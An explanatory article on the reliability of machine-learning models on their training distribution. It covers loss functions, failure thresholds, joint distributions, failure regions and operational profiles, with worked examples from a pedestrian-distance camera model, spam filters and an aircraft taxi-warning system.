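# Reliability of a learned model on the distribution that produced its training data

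## What are the model, the data and the distribution in question?

A learned model is reliable, in one narrow sense, if it avoids failure on new data from the process that produced its training data. A failure is a prediction error above a stated threshold. The sense is narrow because it does not cover the model's behavior on data from other sources. It draws on basic ideas from machine learning and statistics, and on a much older idea of reliability that engineers apply to pumps, relays and aircraft.

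### Supervised learning

Supervised learning builds a predictor from examples. Each example, or case, pairs an input with a label, the answer the predictor should give for that input. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey for philosophers by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, uses the example of a spam filter, where the input is an email's text and metadata and the label is "spam" or "not spam". The predictor, or model, is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). Before training, the engineer has only a family of possible functions, such as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions come close to the labels on the examples.

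The loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label. Suppose a company fits a car with a forward-facing camera and a range sensor, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light. When a pedestrian is in view, the recorder stores one camera image as the input and the range sensor's distance reading in metres as the label. Engineers then train a model to estimate the distance from the image alone, so that later cars can do without the expensive sensor. If the label is 20.0 metres and the model returns 21.2, the loss can be the absolute error, 1.2 metres. A common alternative is the squared error, here 1.44, which penalises large errors more heavily. The engineers still have to decide separately whether an error of 1.2 metres is bad enough to count as a failure.

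A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones. A model with enough freedom can fit the random quirks of its examples as well as any real pattern in them, which is called overfitting. Grote and colleagues compare a straight line with a polynomial of degree five. Moving a single data point barely changes the best-fitting line but can change the best-fitting polynomial a great deal. In the extreme case, a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit the noise very well and then fail on the next batch.

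Engineers therefore hold back some examples as a test set. They use the rest, the training set, to choose the model, and the test set to estimate how well it does. A larger test set gives a better estimate but leaves fewer examples for training. Engineers also have to avoid choosing between candidate models by their test results, because an engineer who does so begins to fit the model to the test set as well. If they avoid this, the success rate on the test set is a statistically unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on future cases from the same probability distribution, as Grote and colleagues explain.

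### The joint distribution

That last condition carries much of the weight. The distribution in question is a joint distribution, written P(X,Y): the probabilities of inputs and labels occurring together. Capital X and Y stand for an input and a label that chance has yet to determine, small x and y for particular ones. The joint distribution is the product of two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

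The first factor, P(X), describes which inputs occur and how often. The second, P(Y|X), is the distribution of labels for a given input. In the camera model's case, P(X) describes, for example, how often images show dusk, rain or a crowded crossing, and P(Y|X) describes which distances go with a given image.

A coarse version of the distribution fits into a small table, with the images sorted into daylight and dusk, and the distances into those below 20 metres and the rest. Suppose 90% of the images show daylight, and the pedestrian is nearer than 20 metres in 40% of the daylight images and 70% of the dusk images, perhaps because the recorder misses distant figures in poor light. Multiplying gives the joint probabilities.

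| | Nearer than 20 m | 20 m or farther | P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Dusk | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The real object has the same structure with vastly more rows, one for every image the camera could produce.

One image can have a distribution of labels, even though the pedestrian stood at one distance, because the image may not contain enough information to fix that distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.75 metres tall at 25 metres and a child 1.05 metres tall at 15 metres both appear 70 pixels high. If the light is too poor to show body proportions or where the feet meet the road, the same blurred figure can go with either distance, and P(Y|X) describes how often each occurs with that image. Noise in the range sensor adds a little more spread. This part of the error comes from the relation between images and distances, so training cannot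 remove it, even in the best possible model.

The two factors also show how a model's average performance comes about. In lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, Shalizi writes the expected loss, the long-run average over the distribution, in a form that keeps the factors apart. With ℓ for the loss and f for the model, it reads:

E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] = ∫ p(x) ( ∫ ℓ(y, f(x)) p(y|x) dy ) dx

The inner integral averages the loss for one input over the labels that input may receive. The outer integral averages the results over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. If the camera model's average loss is 0.5 metres in daylight and 2.0 metres at dusk, its expected loss under the table above is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.0, or 0.65 metres. The engineers control f but not the weights, which come from the distribution.

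The usual theory assumes that every case in a dataset is drawn from the same distribution and that no draw influences another. Textbooks call this "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Video recordings break the assumption. Ten seconds of film at 30 images a second yield 300 images of what may be one pedestrian on one pavement, and the engineers learn far less from these than they would from 300 separate encounters. If they shuffle all the images and split them at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the test set, and the test result overstates the model's performance. Putting each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set removes most of this overlap.

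### What the distribution stands for

Nobody has ever seen a joint distribution of street scenes and distances. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) states that the key assumption is that the samples come from a data distribution, and that we have access only to the samples. It also warns against confusing the data distribution with the probabilities that a fitted model assigns, as it says many other texts do. The source of the data need not have an explicit formula, even if the model has one.

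A concrete process produced the training data. For the camera model, it includes a particular lens at a particular height above the road, a particular range sensor, one city, and a recording season from April to September. It also includes a selection rule that drops every image for which the range sensor returned no reading. It may include annotators, such as contractors who discard any image in which they cannot make out a person. Each of these shapes the distribution, sometimes in ways that nobody intended. Dark clothing reflects less light, so the selection rule will tend to remove distant pedestrians in dark coats. The contractors will remove some of the hardest images. "Pedestrians in the city" is therefore a poor description of the training distribution, the joint distribution from which the training data were drawn, because it omits the lens, the season, the selection rule and the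 contractors.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that models trained on images from specific MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. It lists hospital protocols, patient populations and manufacturers' equipment as sources of the difference. Describing the data as "brain scans" is therefore too loose for a statement about a model's reliability, because the scanner is part of the process that produces the images.

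Some researchers think it is harmful to talk of a true distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, accept the idea as a useful idealisation for very stable settings, such as gambling devices, but reject it for predictions about people. One of their arguments is that the supposed true distribution depends on an unstated choice of population. Suppose the task is to predict who in the United States will commit a crime within a year. If only a few people share a combination of attributes, the proportion of offenders among them can change a good deal depending on whether the population covers 10 years or 20, and the data don't determine which period is right.

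They tested the effect of this choice using census data on income. For each of the four largest US states, they trained pairs of models, one on data from 2017 alone and one on data from 2014 to 2017, and compared their predictions for 2018. With well-tuned models, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%, but accuracy hardly depended on the training period. The choice therefore matters more for estimating one individual's true probability than for estimating an overall error rate, and reliability here means an overall rate.

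Another of their examples is about credit. Among millions of records, three people share a very favourable profile, and two of them happened to default. Taken literally, the population's distribution gives that profile a default probability of two thirds, which no sensible lender would want a model to reproduce. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that the distribution comes from the data, rather than the data from the distribution. They propose to speak of finite populations instead, and prove a version of a classical learning theorem for them. If the sample is large enough and the family of functions is limited in richness, the error rate on the sample is close to the error rate on the whole population for the vast majority of possible samples.

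Their objection is weaker for the camera model's labels, since the distance to a pedestrian is a physical quantity that a second sensor could check. It still applies to P(X), because someone has to decide which streets, months and hours belong to "the" distribution of street scenes, and the recordings don't settle that. The definition of reliability can still work if the training distribution is taken to mean the cases that a specified recording process produced or would produce if it continued unchanged. The finite-population theorem suggests that this reading would weaken little of the mathematics, but the reading does require someone to specify the process.

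*Robustness quantification* (2025), a paper on assessing single predictions of a classifier, distinguishes the distribution of the training set from that of the test set and notes that researchers often tacitly assume the two are equal. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets makes them nearly equal. No similar step matches the training distribution to the operating distribution, which is the joint distribution of the cases the model meets in use. These two may differ if, for example, the company sells its cars in a city with long winters.

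### From engineering to machine learning

Engineers had defined reliability long before they had learned models. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online standard vocabulary, defines it as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval of time and under given conditions. The interval can be expressed in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, as long as the unit is clear. The conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. A companion entry in Electropedia measures this ability as the probability of performing as required between two times t₁ and t₂. A claim that a pump is 99% reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interval and conditions. The claim also presupposes a requirement, and SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from a reference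 work for systems engineers, requires an explicit definition of the function that the system is to perform.

The idea of reliability entered machine learning by several routes. One was *Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, a tutorial that Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) gave in February 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They argued that machine learning lacked a framework for reasoning about failures, whereas the builders of bridges and nuclear power plants had been forced to develop one. They took three principles from reliability engineering: prevent failures, identify them when they occur, and maintain the system by fixing them. They defined reliability broadly, as a system behaving consistently as intended, given a specification of the desired behaviour. The causes of failure they listed included inadequate data, changes of environment, modelling errors and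 poor documentation. They saw a reliability problem in a chest X-ray model that did well at one hospital but markedly worse at two other hospital networks.

Standards bodies borrowed the engineering definition almost word for word. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies it to AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the wording leaves much open, including what it means for a learned model to "perform as required". A Stanford team with CSET funding tried to fill the gap with five separate measurements, one of which was performance on data similar to the training data. For a tumour classifier, that would be accuracy on images from the same imaging sensor that supplied the training images. The team evaluated more than 500 models on three image-recognition tasks and found that most changes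 to training improved one measurement and left the others roughly unchanged, which is a practical reason not to use a single word for all five.

In their account of statistical learning theory, Grote and colleagues equate a model's reliability with its predictive accuracy on samples from its training distribution. They discuss performance under other distributions separately, as robustness.

*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, March 2025) is written for practitioners who want to know why models fail unexpectedly. It attributes failure to one of two causes, a lack of reliability or a lack of robustness, and connects both to engineering concepts and deployment conditions.

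A case is a failure if the model's loss on it exceeds a failure threshold, δ. Reliability is avoiding failure on cases from the training distribution, and robustness is avoiding failure on cases from outside it, although other researchers distinguish the two differently. The engineering definition's "as required" becomes a loss no greater than δ, and its given conditions become the training distribution. There is no time interval, because a model with fixed parameters does not wear out and the natural unit is the single case. Time matters again when engineers consider a whole system in service. For example, Mishra, Rao, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) apply failure rates and the mean time between failures to AI systems, using status data from platforms such as OpenAI's.

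Deciding whether a failure is one of reliability or robustness requires knowing what process produced the training data. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. The error counts against the system's reliability if the process behind the training data produced such scenes, even rarely, and against its robustness if it could not have produced them. The crash report's description of the car's behaviour is consistent with either.

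## When is a prediction error large enough to count as a failure?

Before anyone can assign a failure to reliability or to robustness, someone has to decide which errors are failures. In symbols, the model f fails on a case (x, y) if

ℓ(y, f(x)) > δ

where ℓ is the loss and δ the failure threshold. Saria and Subbaswamy describe reliability engineering as keeping a system "within specified performance limits", and δ is a limit of this kind. The failure probability is the probability that a case drawn from a stated distribution exceeds it, P(ℓ(Y, f(X)) > δ). Raising δ can lower this probability or leave it unchanged, but never increase it.

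The engineers choose both the loss and the threshold, and which predictions count as failures depends only on the combination. An absolute error above 2 metres is the same event as a squared error above 4 square metres, so switching from one loss to the other and adjusting the threshold to match doesn't change which predictions fail. The same switch would change the average loss a great deal.

### Classification and regression

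The standard loss in classification is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so any threshold δ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 counts only the wrong answers as failures. The expected loss is 1 times the probability of a wrong answer plus 0 times the probability of a right one, so it equals the failure probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proves this for classifiers with two classes, assuming each input has one correct label. A spam filter that is right on 97% of emails from its training distribution therefore has a reliability of 0.97.

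The threshold matters again when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the filter's owner assigns a loss of 1 to a spam message that gets through and a loss of 5 to a genuine email that is lost. Both mistakes count as failures if δ = 0, but only the lost email does if δ = 2.

Regression, the prediction of a number, always needs an explicit choice of the tolerance δ. With δ = 0, the camera model would fail on practically every image, since its estimate will almost never match the range sensor to the last decimal. *Learning from Interval Targets* (2025) notes that a classifier's answer is correct or incorrect, whereas in regression people are often satisfied with a prediction within some tolerance of the target. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) points out that certifying one exact value of a continuous output is practically impossible, so a guarantee for a single prediction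 has to cover a bounded range.

Some outputs, such as image captions, are neither categories nor numbers. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) scores how similar two captions are and counts a score below a threshold β as a failure.

### Two models with the same average error

Two hypothetical distance models each have a mean absolute error of 1 metre on the training distribution. Model A is off by 1 metre every time. Model B is exact in 95% of cases and off by 20 metres in the other 5%, which averages to 0.05 × 20 = 1 metre.

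| Failure threshold | Failure probability of A | Failure probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 m | 1 | 0.05 |
| δ = 2 m | 0 | 0.05 |
| δ = 25 m | 0 | 0 |

A never fails when the failure threshold δ is 2 metres but always fails when it is half a metre. B fails in one case out of 20 at either threshold. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on δ and can't be determined from the mean error.

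How the model is used can determine the threshold. If a car brakes to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian, overestimating the distance by more than 2 metres will cause a collision unless a later image corrects the estimate. That makes 2 metres a natural threshold and A the better model. A parking aid that has to place the car within half a metre of a wall would do better with B, provided that something else catches the 20-metre errors. If A always errs in the same direction, engineers can eliminate its error by adding or subtracting a metre.

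The mean does put an upper bound on the failure probability. By Markov's inequality, a loss that is never negative exceeds δ with probability at most the mean divided by δ. For a mean of 1 metre and a threshold of 2 metres, the bound is one half. An engineer who knew only the mean could not tell a model that never fails from one that fails on nearly half of all images. The mean squared error does distinguish model A from model B, at 1 for A and 20 for B, but it ranks A as better whatever the threshold, even at half a metre, where A fails on every case.

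### Unreliable outputs in regression

Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, give a formal account of unreliable regression outputs. They use a discrepancy function d in place of the loss and an error threshold ε in place of δ. A model is ε-good on a case if d(y, f(x)) ≤ ε, and otherwise ε-bad. They want to warn the user when only the input is available, so they turn from the single case to the probability that the model is ε-bad on a given input:

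P_B(x; ε) = P( d(Y, f(x)) ≥ ε | X = x )

An error of exactly ε satisfies both of their inequalities. This rarely matters with continuous measurements, but at a threshold of exactly 1 metre, model A's result would depend entirely on which inequality is applied.

Altieri and colleagues define an ideal detector that raises an alarm when P_B(x; ε) exceeds a second threshold, γ. The first threshold, ε, is the largest tolerable error, and γ is the largest tolerable risk of exceeding ε on a single input. They prove that no other detector catches more of the ε-bad cases at the same rate of false alarms.

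In the camera example, the blurred figure may be a child at 15 metres or an adult at 25. Suppose the child is the right answer for 60% of such images and ε is 2 metres. A model that answers "15 metres" fails with probability 0.4, so a detector with γ = 0.3 raises an alarm and one with γ = 0.5 does not. No answer can do better than 0.4, because no single number lies within 2 metres of both distances. For a model trained to minimise the squared error, the best answer is the weighted average, 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19 metres, which is wrong by 4 or 6 metres and so fails every time. Its expected squared error is only 24, against 40 for the answer "15 metres". Ordinary training may therefore make errors above the threshold more likely on ambiguous images.

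In practice nobody knows the conditional distribution of the labels, so Altieri and colleagues estimate it from the training data. They draw pairs of possible labels from the estimate and compute the error the model would make on each. They then train a scoring function to give high scores to pairs from inputs on which the model did badly and low scores to the rest. The scoring function is meant to compensate for flaws in the estimated distribution.

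They tested the method on eight standard datasets, with three values of ε for each dataset and each kind of error. The share of failures fell sharply as ε rose. On a wine-ratings dataset, the model was ε-bad on 87.4% of test cases at a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations, 65.2% at 0.3 and 46.8% at 0.5. On an energy-use dataset, the share fell from 61.2% to 9.5% as the threshold rose from 0.025 to 0.1.

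The threshold also affected how hard failures were to detect. A common measure is the chance that a detector ranks a random failure above a random success, where guessing scores 50%. Between the lowest and highest thresholds, the best score among the new detectors fell from 95.2% to 72.2% on the wine data but rose from 78.6% to 86.7% on a dataset of robot-arm movement. The method's gains over simpler estimates were smaller, at most 3.7 percentage points. Altieri and colleagues regard each value of the threshold ε as a fundamentally different detection problem and leave the choice to practitioners, who know how much error they can accept.

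The same applies to the discrepancy function. Altieri and colleagues use both the absolute error and a relative error, |y − f(x)| / |f(x)|, which divides by the prediction. If a car's model estimates that a pedestrian 50 metres away is at 100 metres, the relative error is 50%, but if it estimates that a pedestrian 100 metres away is at 50 metres, the relative error is 100%. The overestimate gets the lower figure even though it is the more dangerous mistake, because it delays braking. A loss that counted only overestimates would suit the purpose better.

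With a failure threshold, the user fixes the allowed error and measures how often the model stays within it. In conformal prediction, a popular way to attach error bars to a model's outputs, the user instead fixes how often the error bars must contain the label, for example 95% of the time, and the method determines their width. Altieri and colleagues note that the conformal guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it doesn't give the probability of failure for a particular input.

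Other researchers have since used similar error thresholds, and some derive them from the data. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026), a paper on models that choose actions step by step, sets the threshold using the model's errors on held-out data. The same numerical error in predicting a system's next state can be ordinary in one dataset and a warning sign in another, depending on how random the environment is and how well the model can fit the data.

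*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) counts the worst 50%, then 25%, then 10% of a gene model's predictions as failures, and finds that the same warning signal detects failures best at all three thresholds. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) calls an error catastrophic if it exceeds the 99th percentile, and reaches similar conclusions about detection when the threshold is the 90th percentile.

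A percentile threshold is suitable for testing whether a warning signal identifies a model's worst errors. It cannot measure reliability, because every model exceeds its own 99th percentile in about 1% of cases. In one of the chemistry comparisons, the 99th percentile was 0.693 for one network and 3.04 for another, on a scale where each unit is a factor of ten, so "catastrophic" errors started at a factor of about 5 for the first network and about 1,100 for the second. A threshold for comparing models must therefore be set independently of their own errors.

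### Deriving a tolerable failure rate

Aviation engineers set an upper limit, called a safety objective, on the average probability of an adverse event. The limit is stricter when the event's worst credible outcome is more severe. A minor event, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may have a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, applies this to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in images from a camera that films the scene ahead. Pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missed warning counts as minor. An earlier safety assessment had allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight and halved the figure, partly because an average flight encounters two signs. The resulting objective is 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, or one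 in 5,000.

The system collects 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The number 12 follows from the aircraft's speed, its braking, the pilot's reaction time and the detection distance. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.43 metres a second, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. Since detection has to begin at 85 metres, this leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection.

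The warning fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. Let p be the probability of a miss on one image, and suppose that the images are independent. A particular set of 7 misses and 5 detections then has probability p⁷(1 − p)⁵, and there are 792 ways to choose which 7 images are the misses. Adding the corresponding terms for 8 to 12 misses gives the binomial formula:

P(warning fails) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7, …, 12

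where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124 the first term is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and the whole sum about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the objective. Pai therefore sets 0.124 as the highest tolerable miss rate per image, and requires a rate of at most 0.1 in testing to leave a margin. At 0.1 the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one sign image in ten can, on these assumptions, support a warning that fails once in 20,000 operations.

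The assumptions matter because 12 images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose the images are fully dependent, so that the network either detects the sign in all 12 or misses it in all 12. The miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the warning now fails in 0.1 of operations, which is 500 times the objective. Even with much weaker dependence, if the network misses the sign in all 12 images in one encounter in 5,000, those failures already reach the rate the objective allows.

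The worst case is worse than full dependence. It occurs when the network misses exactly 7 images in some encounters and none in the rest, because misses beyond the seventh cause no further failures. With a miss rate of 0.1, the network misses 1.2 images per encounter on average, enough to make 1.2 / 7, or 17%, of the warnings fail. To guarantee the objective under any form of dependence, the miss rate per image would have to be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124.

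Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends the calculation. He argues that the requirements meet the objective by construction and that the binomial model is used only to set them. Engineers still have to verify that the finished system meets them, using realistic, dependent image sequences. He also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong, so requirements based on random behaviour are the minimum.

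The second ground is stronger. His requirements include the original objective of fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per operation. A network with fully dependent misses would fail that requirement even if it passed the check on single images. The first ground holds only if misses are independent, because a miss rate of 0.1 per image does not by itself ensure that the objective is met. It is best to use 0.124 as a rough design target for the network's performance and to base the safety claim on failures per operation.

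Pai's target leaves out false alarms, which he acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic. He also counts a detection as correct only if the network draws the right box around the sign. A drawn box never matches the true outline exactly, so someone has to set another failure threshold for how much overlap is enough.

### The size and cost of errors

One objection to any threshold is that it discards information. If a third model, C, is exact in 95% of cases and errs by 3 metres in the rest, then B and C are equally reliable at δ = 2 metres, although B's errors are almost seven times as large. This threshold also counts an error of 2.1 metres as a failure but not one of 1.9 metres, although their effects hardly differ.

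Engineers can recover some of this information with a second threshold. With a threshold of 10 metres, B still fails in 5% of cases and C never fails. They can also report an average alongside the failures. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) treats catastrophic failure separately from average performance, and aims to avoid catastrophic failures while keeping average performance good.

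The most complete reply is to plot the failure probability against every possible δ. For model A, this exceedance curve stays at 1 up to 1 metre and then drops to 0. For model B, it stays at 0.05 up to 20 metres. The area under such a curve always equals the mean loss, which is 1 metre for both models (1 × 1 for A and 0.05 × 20 for B), so the mean summarizes the curve without preserving its shape. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) reports accuracy at a relative tolerance of 2%, and also varies the tolerance over an interval to obtain a curve and the area under it. The curve is more informative than the area, because models as different as A and B can have equal areas.

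Even a full curve sorts errors only by size, and errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Overestimating the distance to a pedestrian by 3 metres may be fatal at 10 metres and harmless at 80. Engineers can account for this by making the threshold depend on the distance or the car's speed, or by using a loss that measures the consequences directly.

Someone who knows the loss from every possible error may not need a threshold. Suppose a 1-metre error causes a loss of 1 unit, because the car brakes a little roughly, and a 20-metre error causes a loss of K units. The average loss per case is then 1 unit for model A and 0.05 × K for model B, so B is the better choice whenever K is below 20. The objection holds in such cases, because expected loss is the better guide and a failure probability adds little. It is much weaker where people cannot agree on how to value the harm,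 as with injuries, or where the harm begins at a definite point, as in a collision. Aviation practice accounts for the harm differently, by setting the tolerable failure rate according to the severity of the outcome.

Some researchers keep the loss continuous and let the model withhold its riskiest predictions. Inácio et al. (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, predict the size of each forecast's error and withhold the forecast when the predicted error is large. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, fix the share of cases on which the model abstains and derive the best rule for choosing them. Neither approach requires defining a failure, but someone still has to choose a cut-off or a rejection rate, and that choice also depends on what users can tolerate.

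The people who make these choices may not be the ones who build the model. *Extending AI Failure Modes*, a commentary on the guide by Heim and colleagues, recommends stricter thresholds for more critical risks and describes how an organisation can fail to apply them. A risk team sets a threshold for a critical subpopulation, but nobody turns it into a requirement on the model, or the developer assumes an average threshold instead. If model A's developers use a threshold of 2 metres when the risk team wanted half a metre near schools, they will report no failures, even though the model fails on every image taken there by the risk team's standard.

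## Why does reliability belong to a model and a distribution together?

With the model, the loss and the failure threshold fixed, every conceivable case either is a failure or isn't. The set of all cases on which the model fails is its failure region:

F = { (x, y) : ℓ(y, f(x)) > δ }

Suppose the camera model predicts 20 metres for an image, the loss is the absolute error, and δ is 2 metres. Then F contains every pairing of that image with a label below 18 or above 22 metres. Most of these pairings will never occur. If the image clearly shows an adult about 20 metres away, the range sensor won't return 3 metres, but the pairing of that image with "3 metres" is still in F, because the definition of F doesn't depend on how often a pairing occurs.

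For this reason, we can't tell a good model from a bad one by the size of its failure region. An email can be labeled "spam" or "not spam", and whichever answer a spam filter gives, one of those labels would make it wrong. The failure region of every spam filter therefore contains exactly half of all possible pairings of emails and labels, even if the filter is useless and calls everything spam. The pairings in a good filter's failure region seldom occur, and how often they occur depends on people's email as much as on the filter.

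Reliability therefore needs the joint distribution as well as the failure region:

reliability = 1 − P( (X, Y) ∈ F )

The probability on the right is the failure probability, with (X, Y) drawn from the training distribution.

### The failure probability as an expected loss

For a classifier, the failure probability equals the expected zero-one loss, as Pai proved for two classes. For distances, captions and other outputs with a numerical loss, it equals the expected value of a thresholded loss, which is 1 if the original loss exceeds δ and 0 otherwise. Machine-learning researchers call a model's expected loss on new cases from the distribution its generalisation error, so the failure probability is the generalisation error for a thresholded loss.

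The result is convenient because the theory of generalisation error, including the unbiased estimates from held-out test sets, then applies to reliability without modification.

A thresholded loss is harder to train on because it is flat almost everywhere. If a prediction is off by 6 metres and a small change in the parameters reduces that to 5.9, the loss stays at 1. The usual training methods adjust the parameters by following the slope of the loss, so they make no progress where the slope is zero. Engineers therefore generally train on a smooth loss, such as the squared error, and count failures afterwards. The model that answered "19 metres" for a figure at either 15 or 25 metres failed every time because it was trained on a smooth loss but judged by a thresholded one.

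It helps to split the failure probability by input, as with any expected loss:

P(F) = ∫ p(x) r(x) dx, where r(x) = P( ℓ(Y, f(x)) > δ | X = x )

Here r(x) is the probability of failure on the input x, which is essentially what Altieri and colleagues try to estimate for their alarms. The weights p(x) come from the distribution, and r(x) depends on both the model and the labels.

### Never failing and seldom failing

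"Avoids failure" has a strict reading and a probabilistic one. Under the strict reading, no case in the support of the distribution lies in the failure region. Under the probabilistic reading, P(F) ≤ ε, where ε is the failure probability that users will tolerate, for instance one in 5,000. (Altieri and colleagues use the same letter for an error threshold, which is unrelated.)

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that a program has finitely many possible inputs, because each is a string of bits of limited length. The same is true of digital images and stored distances. If there are finitely many cases, each case in the support has a probability above zero, and the strict reading amounts to setting ε = 0. The proportions then stop mattering, because a failure in one case in a billion disqualifies a model just as a failure in every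 second case does.

Some software engineers, such as Daniels and Tudor (2022) in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, suggest that the reliability of a piece of software is either 1 or 0. That makes sense for a program with a complete specification, because an engineer can in principle prove that the program meets it. But a learned model usually has no specification beyond its labelled examples, and the labels may be noisy.

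Suppose annotators mislabel 1% of emails at random. Every email can then occur with either label, so no filter can meet the strict reading. Even a filter that recognises spam perfectly disagrees with the label in 1% of cases. Its reliability is 0.99, and no other filter can do better, so any ε below 0.01 is unattainable too. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. All of the perfect filter's counted failures are the annotators' mistakes, which is one reason to check the labels before attributing failures to a model.

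For numerical labels, noise makes some failures unavoidable only if it can exceed the threshold. If the range sensor is never off by more than 0.1 metres, its noise doesn't make any failure unavoidable at δ = 2 metres. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, an error above 2 metres is possible in theory, so the strict reading can't be satisfied. But the probability of such an error is below 1 in 10⁸⁸, so the probabilistic reading is unaffected.

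The blurred figures, which may show a child at 15 metres or an adult at 25, are a more serious obstacle, because any answer the model gives will fail on at least 40% of them. If one image in 1,000 is like this, the failure probability can't fall below 0.0004, which is twice the tolerance of one in 5,000. Only changing the inputs, for example by using a sharper camera, would lower that minimum.

### One model in two places

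Suppose the camera model misjudges the distance by more than 2 metres in 0.1% of daytime images, 1% of night images and 20% of images taken in fog. In an inland city, 90% of the images are taken in daytime, 9% at night and 1% in fog. In a coastal town, the proportions are 60%, 30% and 10%. The table shows the results for 10,000 images from each place.

| | Failure rate | City: images | City: failures | Coast: images | Coast: failures |
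|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | 6,000 | 6 |
| Night | 1% | 900 | 9 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Fog | 20% | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| All | | 10,000 | 38 | 10,000 | 236 |

The same model, with identical parameters, has a failure probability of 0.38% in the city and 2.36% on the coast, more than six times as high. If the training data came from the city, the model's reliability is 0.9962, and 2.36% is its failure probability under the coastal operating distribution.

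In the city, fog appears in only 1% of the images but accounts for just over half of the failures. On the coast, it accounts for 85% of them. The overall failure rate is an average of the rates for the three conditions, weighted by how common each condition is, so changing the mix alone could put it anywhere between 0.1% and 20%.

The mix can also change which of two models is more reliable. Suppose a second model fails on 0.3% of daytime images, 1% of night images and 5% of foggy ones, perhaps because its developers collected extra images in fog and gave less attention to the rest. Its failure probability is 0.41% in the city, slightly higher than the original model's, but 0.98% on the coast, less than half the original's.

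The three separate rates are more useful to a buyer than the total, because a buyer who knows the local weather can reweight them. This works only if the images within each condition are alike in both places. If coastal fog is denser than the city's, the 20% no longer applies, and the buyer needs separate rates for thin and dense fog. The subdivision could continue down to single images, each with its own r(x).

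### Operational profiles and failure on demand

Software engineers saw reliability this way long before modern neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a software product's reliability means its reliability "working in a particular environment". They note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

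John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the environment numerically with an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs a system receives in use. For an email program, it might assign 70% to opening a message, 25% to sending one and 5% to searching. Someone who never searches has a different profile and will never encounter a bug in the search function, however bad it is.

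A program and an operational profile together determine the program's probability of failure on demand, which Ladkin and Littlewood define as the probability that its output is incorrect on an input drawn at random from the profile. Littlewood and Strigini consider this the right measure for a system that acts only when another system gets into trouble, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. A shutdown system might stand idle for years, so its rate of failures per hour would be low even if it failed half the time it was needed. For a system that controls a dangerous process continuously, Littlewood and Strigini suggest counting failures over time instead.

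A camera model that processes separate images is closer to the shutdown system. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) also proposes measuring an algorithm's time in calls rather than hours. If the cases are independent and the failure probability is a constant p, the first failure comes after 1/p cases on average, or about 263 pedestrian encounters in the city and 42 on the coast.

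Ladkin and Littlewood say that the future profile must be identical to the one behind the reliability figures, not merely similar. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its critical job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the maintainer's records of past operation don't contain that combination. A customer's inputs may match those records perfectly except that they occasionally include this combination, and the software will fail whenever they do.

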